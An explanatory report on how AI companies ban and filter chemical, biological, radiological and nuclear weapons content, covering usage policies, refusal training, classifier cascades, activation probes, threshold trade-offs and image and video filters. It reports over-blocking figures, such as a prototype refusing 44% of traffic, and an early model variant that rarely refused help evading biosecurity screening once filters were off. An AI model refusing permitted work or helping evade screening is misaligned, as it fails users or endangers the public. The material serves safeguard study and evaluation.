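# Guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content in consumer AI apps: what bans and filters can and cannot stop

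## What do consumer AI products forbid, and how is the ban enforced?

Companies that offer chatbots and image and video generators to the public forbid customers from using these products to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such weapons kill or injure through poison, infection, scattered radioactive material or a nuclear explosion. The ban appears in a usage policy, sometimes called an acceptable use policy, the published rules that users accept along with the terms of service. Companies enforce it with guardrails: training that makes the model decline certain requests, automatic filters on prompts and outputs, and staff who review suspicious accounts.

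A company's policy can forbid a use, but it cannot block an output. When somebody types a forbidden request, only the model's training or a filter can prevent an answer, unless staff have already closed the account. The strictness of a policy is therefore not a reliable sign of how well the product is guarded.

### The wording of the rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the Claude chatbot and everything built on it, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the generative AI in Google's products. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, until recently called xAI, applies to the chatbot Grok. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and not to the Meta AI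 app.

The table compares what each company wrote about the four hazards, precursors (the ingredients of a weapon) and delivery (getting the weapon to a target).

| Company | Hazards named | Precursors | Delivery | Form of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four, as "CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives) | No | No | Purpose |
| Anthropic | All four, spelled out | Yes | Yes | Purpose |
| Google | None | No | No | Content |
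| SpaceXSI | Chemical and biological; the rest only as "weapons of mass destruction" | No | No | Purpose |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Chemical, biological, nuclear | Only through the US statutes it cites | Only through those statutes | Purpose |

OpenAI's only rule on these weapons is one line banning "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". Anthropic's much longer rule covers designing, synthesizing, buying and testing weapons, planning attacks, and technology critical to a weapon, such as the enrichment of fissile material. A separate clause covers altering a chemical or biological agent to make it deadlier or harder to detect. Google's closest rule bans content that gives instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. A chatbot answer about a radiological device would have to fall under that rule or under the bans on content that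 facilitates terrorism or violence. Meta's ban on "nuclear industries or applications" is oddly broad and, read literally, applies even to an engineer at a nuclear power station.

The length of these clauses is a poor basis for ranking the products. A longer clause gives the user more information and leaves the company less room to dispute its meaning, but nobody outside Google can infer from its short policy how its filters treat a question about nerve agents.

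The distinction in the last column matters because a ban on a purpose depends on what the user means to do, while a ban on content depends on the words that appear on the screen, whoever asked for them. Under OpenAI's rule, a historian may ask why armies first used poison gas, but someone planning an attack breaks the rule even by asking for a chemical supplier's opening hours. Google takes the second approach to the model's own behaviour in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which state that Gemini should not produce guides for building weapons. Google's policy for users also takes purpose into account, since the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

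Filters check text, and perhaps an account's history, but they can't detect a user's purpose. A company that bans certain purposes must therefore enforce the ban largely by restricting content. This can block permitted uses or allow prohibited ones when knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. For example, a vaccine developer needs to know how a virus enters a human cell, and an attacker might need to know it too.

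Anthropic states in its policy that its real-time safeguards may block an answer, and that a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. Stopping a harmless or legitimate request is usually called over-blocking. Some of the people affected can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program; programmes of this kind are called trusted access. A laboratory might apply because of the policy's clause on altering biological agents. Weakening a virus for a vaccine also changes its virulence, and only the heading above the clause, which concerns weapons, makes it clear that Anthropic did not have such work in mind. OpenAI handles the same problem by granting particular partners case-by-case exceptions for uses it would otherwise prohibit.

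### How the wording changed

Anthropic wrote its ban in several stages. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) sorted prohibitions by kind of content and listed weapons under illegal or highly regulated goods. By June 2024, its *Usage Policy* (2024) had recast the headings as instructions to the user ("Do not…"). The new policy included a general ban on producing, designing or distributing weapons, explosives and dangerous materials, but did not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

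Anthropic added the explicit CBRN wording in a revision that it announced on 15 August 2025 and put into force on 15 September. The new clause, preserved in the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, a site that archives company terms, prohibited the development of high-yield explosives and of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons "or their precursors", along with modifications to evade detection or medical treatment. *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic's announcement, discussed cyber attacks, political content, law enforcement and advice to consumers, but left out the weapons clause. Anthropic called the announcement a summary of some of the changes.

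The revision changed little for finished weapons, since the general ban of 2024 already covered a nerve agent as a system designed to kill people. It made more difference for precursors. A precursor can be an ordinary industrial chemical, so a user could have argued that a question about one had nothing to do with weapons. Naming precursors in the policy rules out that argument when staff review an account. The current text, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, extends the ban further with the clauses on critical technology and altered agents.

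On 29 October 2025, OpenAI adopted a single set of policies for all its products and services. Its January 2024 policy had included guidance specific to each service. The same rule on weapons has since applied to ChatGPT's answers and to clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, whose output later became a test of that rule. The rule's wording has not changed since OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

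A company can also loosen its usage policy whenever it likes. OpenAI expressly prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, according to *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (Biddle, 2024) in The Intercept. OpenAI then removed those words and described the new version in its changelog as clearer. It now allows national security work that it has reviewed and approved.

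### What a ban does by itself

Even if a written ban stops nothing, it tells honest users where the limit lies and gives the company grounds to act against dishonest ones. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts usage policies with model cards, the descriptive notes that developers publish about a model. Developers may list some uses as out of scope in a model card, but a prohibition in a usage policy carries more weight because a model card is not an enforceable contract and the terms of service seldom refer to it.

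The amount of proof companies require before acting varies. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to suspend a user if it learned of a violation. Now it need only suspect one, though it has added a warning to the list of possible responses. On its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google promises to notify users of confirmed violations and says that repeat violators may lose access to its AI products or have their whole Google account restricted. OpenAI and Google both offer an appeal. These policies do not describe how suspensions have affected users in practice.

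The ban also sets the standard for judging an output. If a tester reports that a chatbot explained something about a toxin, that is a failure only if the explanation broke a rule. An outsider can judge this from the transcript when the rule bans certain content. But when the rule bans certain purposes, the same transcript may show no violation, because the tester did not intend to build a weapon. The outsider must then judge whether the answer would have helped someone who did.

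A company that releases an open-weight model has to rely more than usual on its written ban. Once somebody has downloaded Llama 4 and runs it privately, Meta has no account to suspend and no filter of its own between the user and the model. Only the licence and whatever refusals Meta trained into the model remain.

### The layers that stop an output

A company that hosts its AI product can intervene at several points. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, summarizes the protections against cyber misuse as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection and disruption after the fact. Companies protect against CBRN content in similar ways.

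The first layer is refusal training, in which the company trains the model itself to decline a forbidden request or give only a safe, general answer. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

An input filter is a classifier, a separate model that labels the user's request as allowed or forbidden. The system can block any request labeled forbidden, whatever the main model would have answered.

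An output filter applies the same kind of label to the answer. It is meant to catch forbidden replies to requests that look harmless. Some companies filter in two stages: a fast check runs on everything, and a slower model, called a reasoning monitor, checks the doubtful cases.

Account review takes place over a longer period. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated tools that scan content and behaviour for signs of a violation, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known forbidden ones). Trained staff then assess flagged conversations in context, and OpenAI can withdraw the user's access. A reviewer can notice a pattern across many conversations that no single message would reveal. But the review may happen after the user has received the answer, so it mostly prevents later answers.

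Stacking layers can reduce the number of forbidden answers that reach users. If the model wrongly answers one forbidden request in ten, and a filter misses one forbidden answer in ten, together they let through one in a hundred. That figure holds only if the two fail independently, which is doubtful because wording that gets past the model may well get past a filter trained on similar examples. Account review relies on different evidence, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

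Meta's case for releasing its model Muse Spark depends mainly on these layers being as effective as the company believes. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before any safeguards. It still put the model into the Meta AI app because it judged that several layers of mitigation reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Meta kept the same layers for a later version and cited strong refusal scores on hazardous chemistry and biology work in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026).

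### The terms for judging a filter

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of truly forbidden items that it catches. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are truly forbidden. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send a million messages, of which 100 are forbidden. The filter catches 90 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, which sounds like a low rate but comes to about 1,000 messages. Precision is then

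90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

Eleven of every twelve flagged messages are innocent because forbidden messages are so rare, not because the filter in this example is bad. A company can raise precision by making the filter less sensitive, but recall will usually fall. Treating every block as a violation would therefore be rash, and a company that suspended accounts on the filter's label alone would mostly suspend the wrong people.

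Companies find and fix faults in their guardrails through red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a product break its own rules. SpaceXSI, for instance, forbids users to circumvent its safeguards unless they belong to an "official Red Team" or have its written consent. (xAI's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy* required only the company's "official blessing".) Anthropic runs bug bounty programmes for faults in its classifiers, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. Requiring authorisation affects the public evidence on guardrails, because OpenAI, for example, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". A journalist who tests ChatGPT's guardrails without asking first therefore breaks the policy whose enforcement they want to examine.

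Companies publish many of their own results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists attempts to get round its rules significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI bases this claim on its own offline tests and on a programme of internal and external testing.

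Recall and precision count every forbidden answer equally, no matter how much it would help an attacker. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI than with the other means available. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a library textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the paragraph breaks the policy, but one that finds the mistake in a failed experiment may provide a lot to a person who has no expert to ask.

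## How does a filter decide whether to block a text answer?

A text filter gives each message a score or a label, and the system blocks the message if the score passes a threshold or the label is forbidden. OpenAI and Anthropic both filter in two stages, and what gets blocked depends largely on where each company sets its thresholds.

### One question on its way through ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites, run code and use a person's files. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it reserves for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the decision as a precaution. Along with this classification, it applied a filter to all of the agent's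 traffic.

To decide what the filter should block, OpenAI worked through the steps of a biological attack with outside experts, then drew up a taxonomy with three main categories.

| Category | What belongs in it | What an ordinary user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with making or using a weapon that hardly ever has a legitimate purpose | A refusal |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying an agent that replicates itself | At most a safe, general answer |
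| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not by themselves let anyone run an experiment or obtain materials | An answer |

Suppose a doctoral student working on a vaccine asks the agent why the weakened virus in her cultures grows so slowly. In OpenAI's system, her message goes first to the topic classifier, a fast model that checks only whether a message is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. Because hers is about biology, it then goes to the reasoning monitor, which determines which category of the taxonomy, if any, it belongs to. A request for train times to Lisbon would skip this second check.

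In each turn of the conversation, the system runs these checks on the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. An agent needs more checks than a plain chatbot because a harmless question can lead it to a web page full of laboratory instructions, which a filter on the user's messages alone would miss.

If the agent explains in general terms why weakened viruses tend to grow slowly, the monitor should label the answer low-risk, and the student can read it. If the agent diagnoses her particular experiment and suggests changes, the monitor should label the answer high-risk and block it, because it gives real help with growing a self-replicating biological agent. Her good purpose makes no difference, since OpenAI explicitly included work on vaccines and medicines in the high-risk category. She would have to apply for trusted access, under which the agent gives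 detailed answers on dual-use topics but still withholds anything in the weaponization category.

The agent's refusal training often keeps the answer safe already, so the filter is there to catch the unsafe answers that remain. When OpenAI tested this training alone, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of a set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic.

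The agent showed users a running summary of its work, which the filter did not fully cover. OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden material might appear there briefly even if the filter then blocked the final answer, but thought such fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

### What the scores measure

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample of prompts and answers representative of real traffic, and set the threshold to achieve a recall of at least 0.95. The classifier's recall was 0.960 and its precision was 0.737. This means that 4 of every 100 biology items never reached the monitor, and about 26 of every 100 items that the classifier passed on had nothing to do with biology. Passing on an unrelated item uses some extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer unless the monitor also misjudges the item.

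The reasoning monitor scored lower, with a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, on a test that OpenAI deliberately made hard. The test included items that an earlier version of the monitor had wrongly let through, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biologists labeled each item by hand. A monitor that catches 84% of such items probably catches a larger share of ordinary ones, but this test did not measure that share.

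It is tempting to multiply the two recalls, 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80, and conclude that the system catches 80% of dangerous content. The calculation that would give the right answer is

recall of the system = (share of dangerous items that the classifier passes on) × (share of those that the monitor flags).

Neither published number is the right input for this formula. The 0.960 is the share of *all* biology that the classifier passes on, and most biology conversations are about things like homework, illness and gardening. A dangerous request might be more obviously biological than those, or someone might have worded it to seem less so. The 0.838 comes from a collection of hard cases, not from the items the classifier passes on in normal use. The multiplication also ignores repeated scans, which give the system more than one chance to catch the same conversation. The true figure could be well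 above 80% or below it.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported scores for the whole system of filters around the GPT-5.6 models. Recall for biology was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on the models' answers and 94.8% overall. The test again used difficult material, including real borderline cases, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Because these scores cover the whole system, there is no need to multiply scores from different tests.

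These figures also allow a rough check on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If prompt misses and answer misses were unrelated, the system would miss 12.3% × 10.3%, or about 1.3%, of the harmful conversations. It actually missed 5.2%, about four times as many. On that reading, a harmful conversation that gets past the prompt check is much more likely than average to get past the answer check too. OpenAI didn't publish precision alongside these recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless conversations the system also flagged.

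### What had changed by GPT-6 Astra

The system that OpenAI built around GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 still has a topic classifier and a reasoning monitor, which read text, but it also examines numbers the model computes as it writes. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one, and before producing each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Certain patterns in the activations tend to come before harmful text. OpenAI trains activation classifiers to detect these patterns, separately for each model because the patterns differ. It introduced the technique with two of the GPT-5.6 models.

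When an activation classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a filter that waited for the finished answer might act after the user had read most of it. OpenAI applies this mechanism only to higher-risk uses.

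Every conversation passes through the two-stage check, which now covers cyber attacks as well as biology and chemistry. Several topic classifiers run at once, some of them on activations, and a flag from any one sends the content to the monitor. Using several classifiers catches more of the relevant content at the first stage but also sends more content to the monitor. The monitor is a model trained to classify text under OpenAI's taxonomy, similar to the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard. It enforces a stricter limit than the main model's training, for example by blocking help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment.

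OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers and says this is meant to make the layers less likely to fail together. The refusals are also stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's tests without any filters, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 94.3% for Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, compared with 91.1%. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, twice Sol's rate.

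The filters can still matter a lot when a company updates the model underneath them. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, an early variant of Astra's successor rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI had switched off the biological filters. Variants with the full safeguards always refused, so the filters were apparently responsible for almost all of the refusals at that stage. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all the requests even with the filters off.

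### Filters trained from a written list

A filter needs examples of what to block, and real conversations contain too few of them, so Anthropic wrote rules and had a language model invent the examples. The rules, called a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describe categories of forbidden and permitted content in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, for example, the forbidden list included acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household products.

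A model without safety training then wrote questions in all of these categories, along with harmless and harmful answers. Anthropic translated and reworded these examples to produce more, added ordinary harmless queries, and trained the classifiers on the combined set. When a new hazard appears, the company can change the list and generate new training data without waiting for examples from real attacks.

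The list of permitted content is as important as the list of forbidden content, because a classifier trained on the names of toxins only in harmful examples is likely to block a toxicology lecture. Sharma and colleagues considered the permitted categories essential for limiting over-blocking. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight filter built in a similar way, lists legitimate contexts such as journalism, history, legal discussion and support for victims. It also describes generating harmless examples that share the topics and vocabulary of harmful prompts but differ in intent, so that the filter would have to learn more than a list of alarming words.

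Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t* and θ is the threshold, the system stops at the first token for which

*p*ₜ > θ.

One high estimate is enough to stop an answer, because later estimates cannot undo the stop. During training, the researchers therefore gradually shifted the weight from each separate estimate to the highest one so far. Even when an estimate is correct, text can still get through if the surrounding software is slow to act on it. In one test, a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

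The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then enlarged the permitted list, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. They kept some attempts to defeat the safeguards out of the training data and used them to test the new version, which covered only chemical weapons. The model blocked 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

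The refusal figure deserves some caution because the increase amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations the researchers measured. It was also more noticeable on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the improved method to their broader CBRN list, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the refusal figure.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. Whether a reply such as "yes, but double the amount" is harmful depends on the question it answers. The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute, and most of the later work went into reducing that.

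The researchers did this with a two-stage check like OpenAI's, known as a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected the great majority of examples that did not contain the object. The first stage of OpenAI's cascade checks for a topic, whereas the first stage of Anthropic's checks for signs of misuse.

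In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. It takes activations that Claude has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, while σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for one of Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

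The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. An ordinary training method would teach the probe to give those innocent openings high scores. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score on a harmless opening carried almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a flag.

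If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the raw scores (before σ) of both:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3 (both invented), the total is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. Neither score automatically overrides the other. Combining the probe and classifier works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, presumably because the probe uses activations and the classifier uses text.

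The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious fault if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the filters (first row = 100) | Serious faults per million test queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
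| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computing when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The evidence on faults is weaker than the evidence for this saving, since testers found only two faults in the exchange classifier and one in the final system.

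How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the version of the older design that the researchers rebuilt for this comparison, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two designs in the middle of the table. The probe made the filter use less compute and apparently made it harder to defeat, but it did not reduce over-blocking.

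### Why most blocked conversations are harmless

The earlier example of a filter with 8% precision assumed 100 forbidden messages in a million. Take a hypothetical service whose filter has the same error rates, but where only 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. The filter catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, about 1,000 conversations, so the share of its flags that are correct is

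9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls almost in proportion as harmful conversations become rarer. For half of the flags to be correct here, the filter could wrongly block only about nine harmless conversations in the million.

Ten in a million is a guess, but a reasonable order of magnitude. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the model and estimated that about 86 turns in a million would break its rules on harassment. Serious attempts to obtain a weapon are presumably much less common than harassment.

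Without the cascade, there would be far more mistaken blocks. In a month of Claude traffic, Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had blocked every exchange it passed on, there would have been roughly a hundred times as many blocks.

These averages also don't show who gets blocked. If 20,000 of the hypothetical million conversations concern biology and all 1,000 mistaken blocks fall among them, one in twenty biology conversations is blocked by mistake. Real filters probably also make more mistakes with researchers, the users most likely to need an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

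### What a threshold trades

The company can change these numbers by moving the threshold, without retraining anything. The table below is also hypothetical, and its middle row is the filter from the example above.

| Score needed for a block | Harmful conversations caught, of 10 | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
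| High | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches two more harmful conversations but blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 450 for each harmful one caught. Lowering it again catches the last harmful conversation but blocks another 4,000 harmless ones. This ratio usually rises as the threshold falls, because the remaining harmful conversations are those that most resemble ordinary science. Only a better filter can catch more harmful conversations without blocking more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data both had this effect.

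OpenAI and Anthropic have set their filters' thresholds in opposite ways. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set a minimum recall for the topic classifier and said it had favoured recall over precision throughout, accepting that the filter would sometimes block safe uses. Anthropic set a maximum for mistaken refusals, then tried to catch as much harmful content as possible within it. In 2025, one of its limits was that the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. For most of the comparisons in 2026, it tuned the filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic's method gives users a more predictable service, but the number of harmful answers that get through then depends on the filter's quality.

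Neither method can show that a threshold is right. With the hypothetical figures, the low threshold makes sense only if one missed conversation does more harm than 4,000 mistaken refusals. That may well be the case if the conversation gives detailed help with a pandemic virus, but surely not if it only repeats a paragraph that anyone can find in a library.

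## How are image and video generators guarded?

Image and video generators can give out forbidden information in more forms than a chatbot can. A diagram can show how the parts of a device fit together, a caption can list quantities, and a narrator can read out instructions over pictures of something else. Users can also upload pictures, so part of a request may never appear in the words they type. A company that checked only the typed words would miss most of this, and an answer that its text filter blocks in the chat could still reach the user as a poster.

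Images and videos are easier to guard than text in one respect, because a company can check a finished image or video before showing it to the user, while a text filter may have to interrupt an answer partway through. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the first version of the company's video generator, making a video already takes a few seconds, so there is time for precise checks without making the user wait longer.

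Combinations of words and pictures are harder to filter. Suppose someone uploads an unlabeled drawing of laboratory equipment and asks the generator to add labels. The drawing could come from a school textbook and the request mentions nothing dangerous, so a filter has to check the two together. For the first Sora, OpenAI adapted one of its language models to analyze the upload, the prompt and the output together. Its examples for this filter were deceptive content and other people's material, not weapons. Before the release, red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations and found gaps in the filters for both inputs and outputs. This convinced OpenAI that it needed stronger classifiers to stop people from turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos.

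A video also contains many pictures, each of which a filter can misjudge. The classifiers that OpenAI used for child safety in the first Sora scanned two frames per second, or 40 in a clip of the maximum length of 20 seconds. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand and that a single flag blocks the whole clip. If the mistakes were independent, the share of harmless 20-second clips that it blocked would be

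1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

The real share would be lower, since neighbouring frames look alike and a filter tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Still, an error rate tolerable for single images can be too high for video.

### What Sora 2 checked

OpenAI released Sora 2, which added synchronized sound, on 30 September 2025 along with an app for sharing short clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists what its safety models check: prompts, video frames, audio transcripts, written scene descriptions, and user comments. If a classifier flagged the prompt, the app made no video. After generation, a reasoning monitor for text and images checked the video and could block it. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to clips in the app's public feed than to clips in general.

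At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of videos and of photographs showing realistic people. Refusing a type of input altogether is more dependable than filtering it. But OpenAI introduced these restrictions because of deepfakes, and they did not apply to typed requests, such as one for a video on nerve agents.

For sound, the filters relied on transcripts of speech, which a text filter can check. This method depends on an accurate transcript and covers only spoken words. OpenAI acknowledged in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that perfect protection is difficult for audio.

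To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which is meant to carry out requests instead of refusing them. It then measured what share of the unsafe videos the filters blocked (their recall) and what share of the harmless ones they let through.

| Kind of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
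|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual, showing a real person | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Hate and extremism | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual, not showing a real person | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Graphic violence | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The filters caught almost every unsafe video about self-harm, but they also blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones, the highest such rate in the test. Catching more unsafe videos usually means blocking more harmless ones, and OpenAI apparently chose a different balance for different subjects.

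None of the six rows is for CBRN content. The red teamers' list of subjects included "wrongdoing", which might cover weapons, but OpenAI published no score for that either. The system card therefore doesn't show how many videos about poison gas or radiological devices Sora 2 would have blocked.

In 2024, OpenAI found no evidence that the first Sora posed a significant CBRN risk. It associated such risks with models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, which it considered beyond a video generator's scope. This reasoning was reasonable for a tool used mainly to make short films, but it is less convincing for Sora 2, whose characters could talk and so could deliver a science lesson. The Sora 2 system card has no CBRN assessment.

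### NPR's test of the app

Within days of the app's release, the American public radio network NPR found that the app refused many prompts but still made short videos on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Kiss reality goodbye*, 2025). NPR considered this a direct contradiction of OpenAI's usage policies. It did not share the videos and reported that they contained errors that would make them useless to anyone looking for this kind of information. The app also made clips of a drone attack on a power plant and of Richard Nixon announcing that the Moon landing was faked.

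NPR didn't report how many prompts it had tried or how many CBRN videos it had obtained, so its test can't show how often the filters failed. It doesn't even show that they were weaker on CBRN than on the six subjects in OpenAI's table. Suppose the filters caught 95% of unsafe CBRN videos, about the same as for violence. The chance that at least one of 20 unrelated attempts got through would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

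A journalist who tried for an afternoon could easily find a failure in a filter that good. The filters may have been much worse, but only a larger test that counted the attempts could have shown whether they were.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it checked Sora's prompts, frames and transcripts for unsafe content, such as sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm. It had made its rules stricter than those for still images because of Sora's realism, motion and sound. It did not mention CBRN content or NPR's earlier finding, so its account does not settle the question either.

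By then OpenAI was about to discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the company would shut down the app, website and developer interface to concentrate its staff and computing power elsewhere, and did not list safety as a reason. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so nobody can repeat NPR's test on it.

### The biology test of ChatGPT Images 2.0

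Five days before Sora closed, OpenAI published a system card for a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, and this time it had tested for biological and chemical risk. The generator can draw detailed pictures with dense text, and in its thinking mode it can search the web and reason about a request before drawing. An infographic made this way is much like a researched written answer, so the argument that scientific knowledge is beyond a media generator's scope no longer applies.

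According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the generator, the company tested it with prompts meant to produce an image, such as an infographic, that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins. A bioweapons expert assessed the results at OpenAI's request and judged that, in "limited cases", the images were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task.

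OpenAI did not publish the number of images or the share that worried the expert. It did not compare novices who had the images with novices who had only a search engine, as a study of uplift would. The finding is one expert's opinion that a few pictures might help. But the expert was judging whether the content was correct, which NPR's journalists could do only roughly and an ordinary content filter may not do at all.

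OpenAI responded by treating the generator as if it had High capability in biology, the same precaution it had taken with ChatGPT agent. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images. Whether a picture gives a general explanation or practical help can depend on the drawing as much as the words.

OpenAI enforces the new policy at several points. Classifiers check the typed request before it reaches the image generator. A reasoning monitor then checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator, including any photograph the user wants to edit, and the finished image. Generation stops if the monitor finds a violation in any picture. OpenAI also uses the monitor's findings, along with other signals, to detect misuse by an account over time.

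OpenAI assembled 772 images in the biology risk category to test the monitor. It reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar filters for text, but published neither score. "Comparable" is hard to interpret because OpenAI's scores for text vary with the system and the test. The monitor for ChatGPT agent had a recall of 83.8% on a deliberately hard set. If all 772 images were violations, the image monitor would have missed about 125 of them at that recall, or about 39 at a recall of 95%.

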